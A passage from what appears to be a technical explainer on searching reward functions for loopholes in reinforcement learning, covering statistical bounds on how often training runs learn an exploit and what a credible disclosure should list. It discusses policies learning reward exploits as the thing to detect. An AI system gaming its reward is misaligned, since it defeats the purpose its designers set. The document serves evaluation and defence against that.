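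The designers could therefore say, with 95% confidence, that a run drawn at random from this plan has less than a 4.9% chance of learning an exploit that their inspection would catch. The claim covers this draft, this simulator and these training lengths. If tests show that the inspection catches 80% of exploits, and its misses are independent, the limit for all exploits, whether caught or missed, rises to 4.9% / 0.8, or 6.1%.

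They could not say that the reward has no loophole, or even that full-length PPO seldom finds one, since only four runs support that. If the real robot will learn with full-length PPO, they should spend more of the budget on those runs. The equal split makes sense only while they don't know which algorithm they will use or which is most likely to find a loophole.

If nine SAC runs fail to learn, meaning they never reach the minimum score, 51 runs remain and the bound for the whole plan rises to 5.7%. Replacing the failed runs restores the count to 60, but the bound then applies only to runs that learn.

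### What to disclose

Published compute statements are a useful start. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* lists about 1,000 GPU-hours for failed runs, pilots and choosing settings, which is 2% of the 48,000 hours in the original study. Lyu and colleagues list separate totals for their audits, pilots, main runs, patched runs and runs with two planted patterns. But hours don't show how many runs failed or why, which a reader needs to know to check a bound.

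A credible report on a loophole search would give:

- the exact draft reward, and every earlier draft with the exploit that led to its repair
- every configuration, including the starting policy, network size, training length and simulator version
- the seeds, with a note on what each one controls
- the number of runs that the team started, finished and excluded, and the rule for excluding them
- the stopping rule and the number of rounds, since a clean fifth round is weaker evidence than a clean first one
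- who or what inspected each run, how many episodes and checkpoints they examined, and how often the method caught known exploits
- every planted loophole, who planted it and whether the search found it
- the number of clean runs and the upper bound for each algorithm and training length, as well as for the whole search
- the hardware, the GPU-hours and the hours that people spent on inspection
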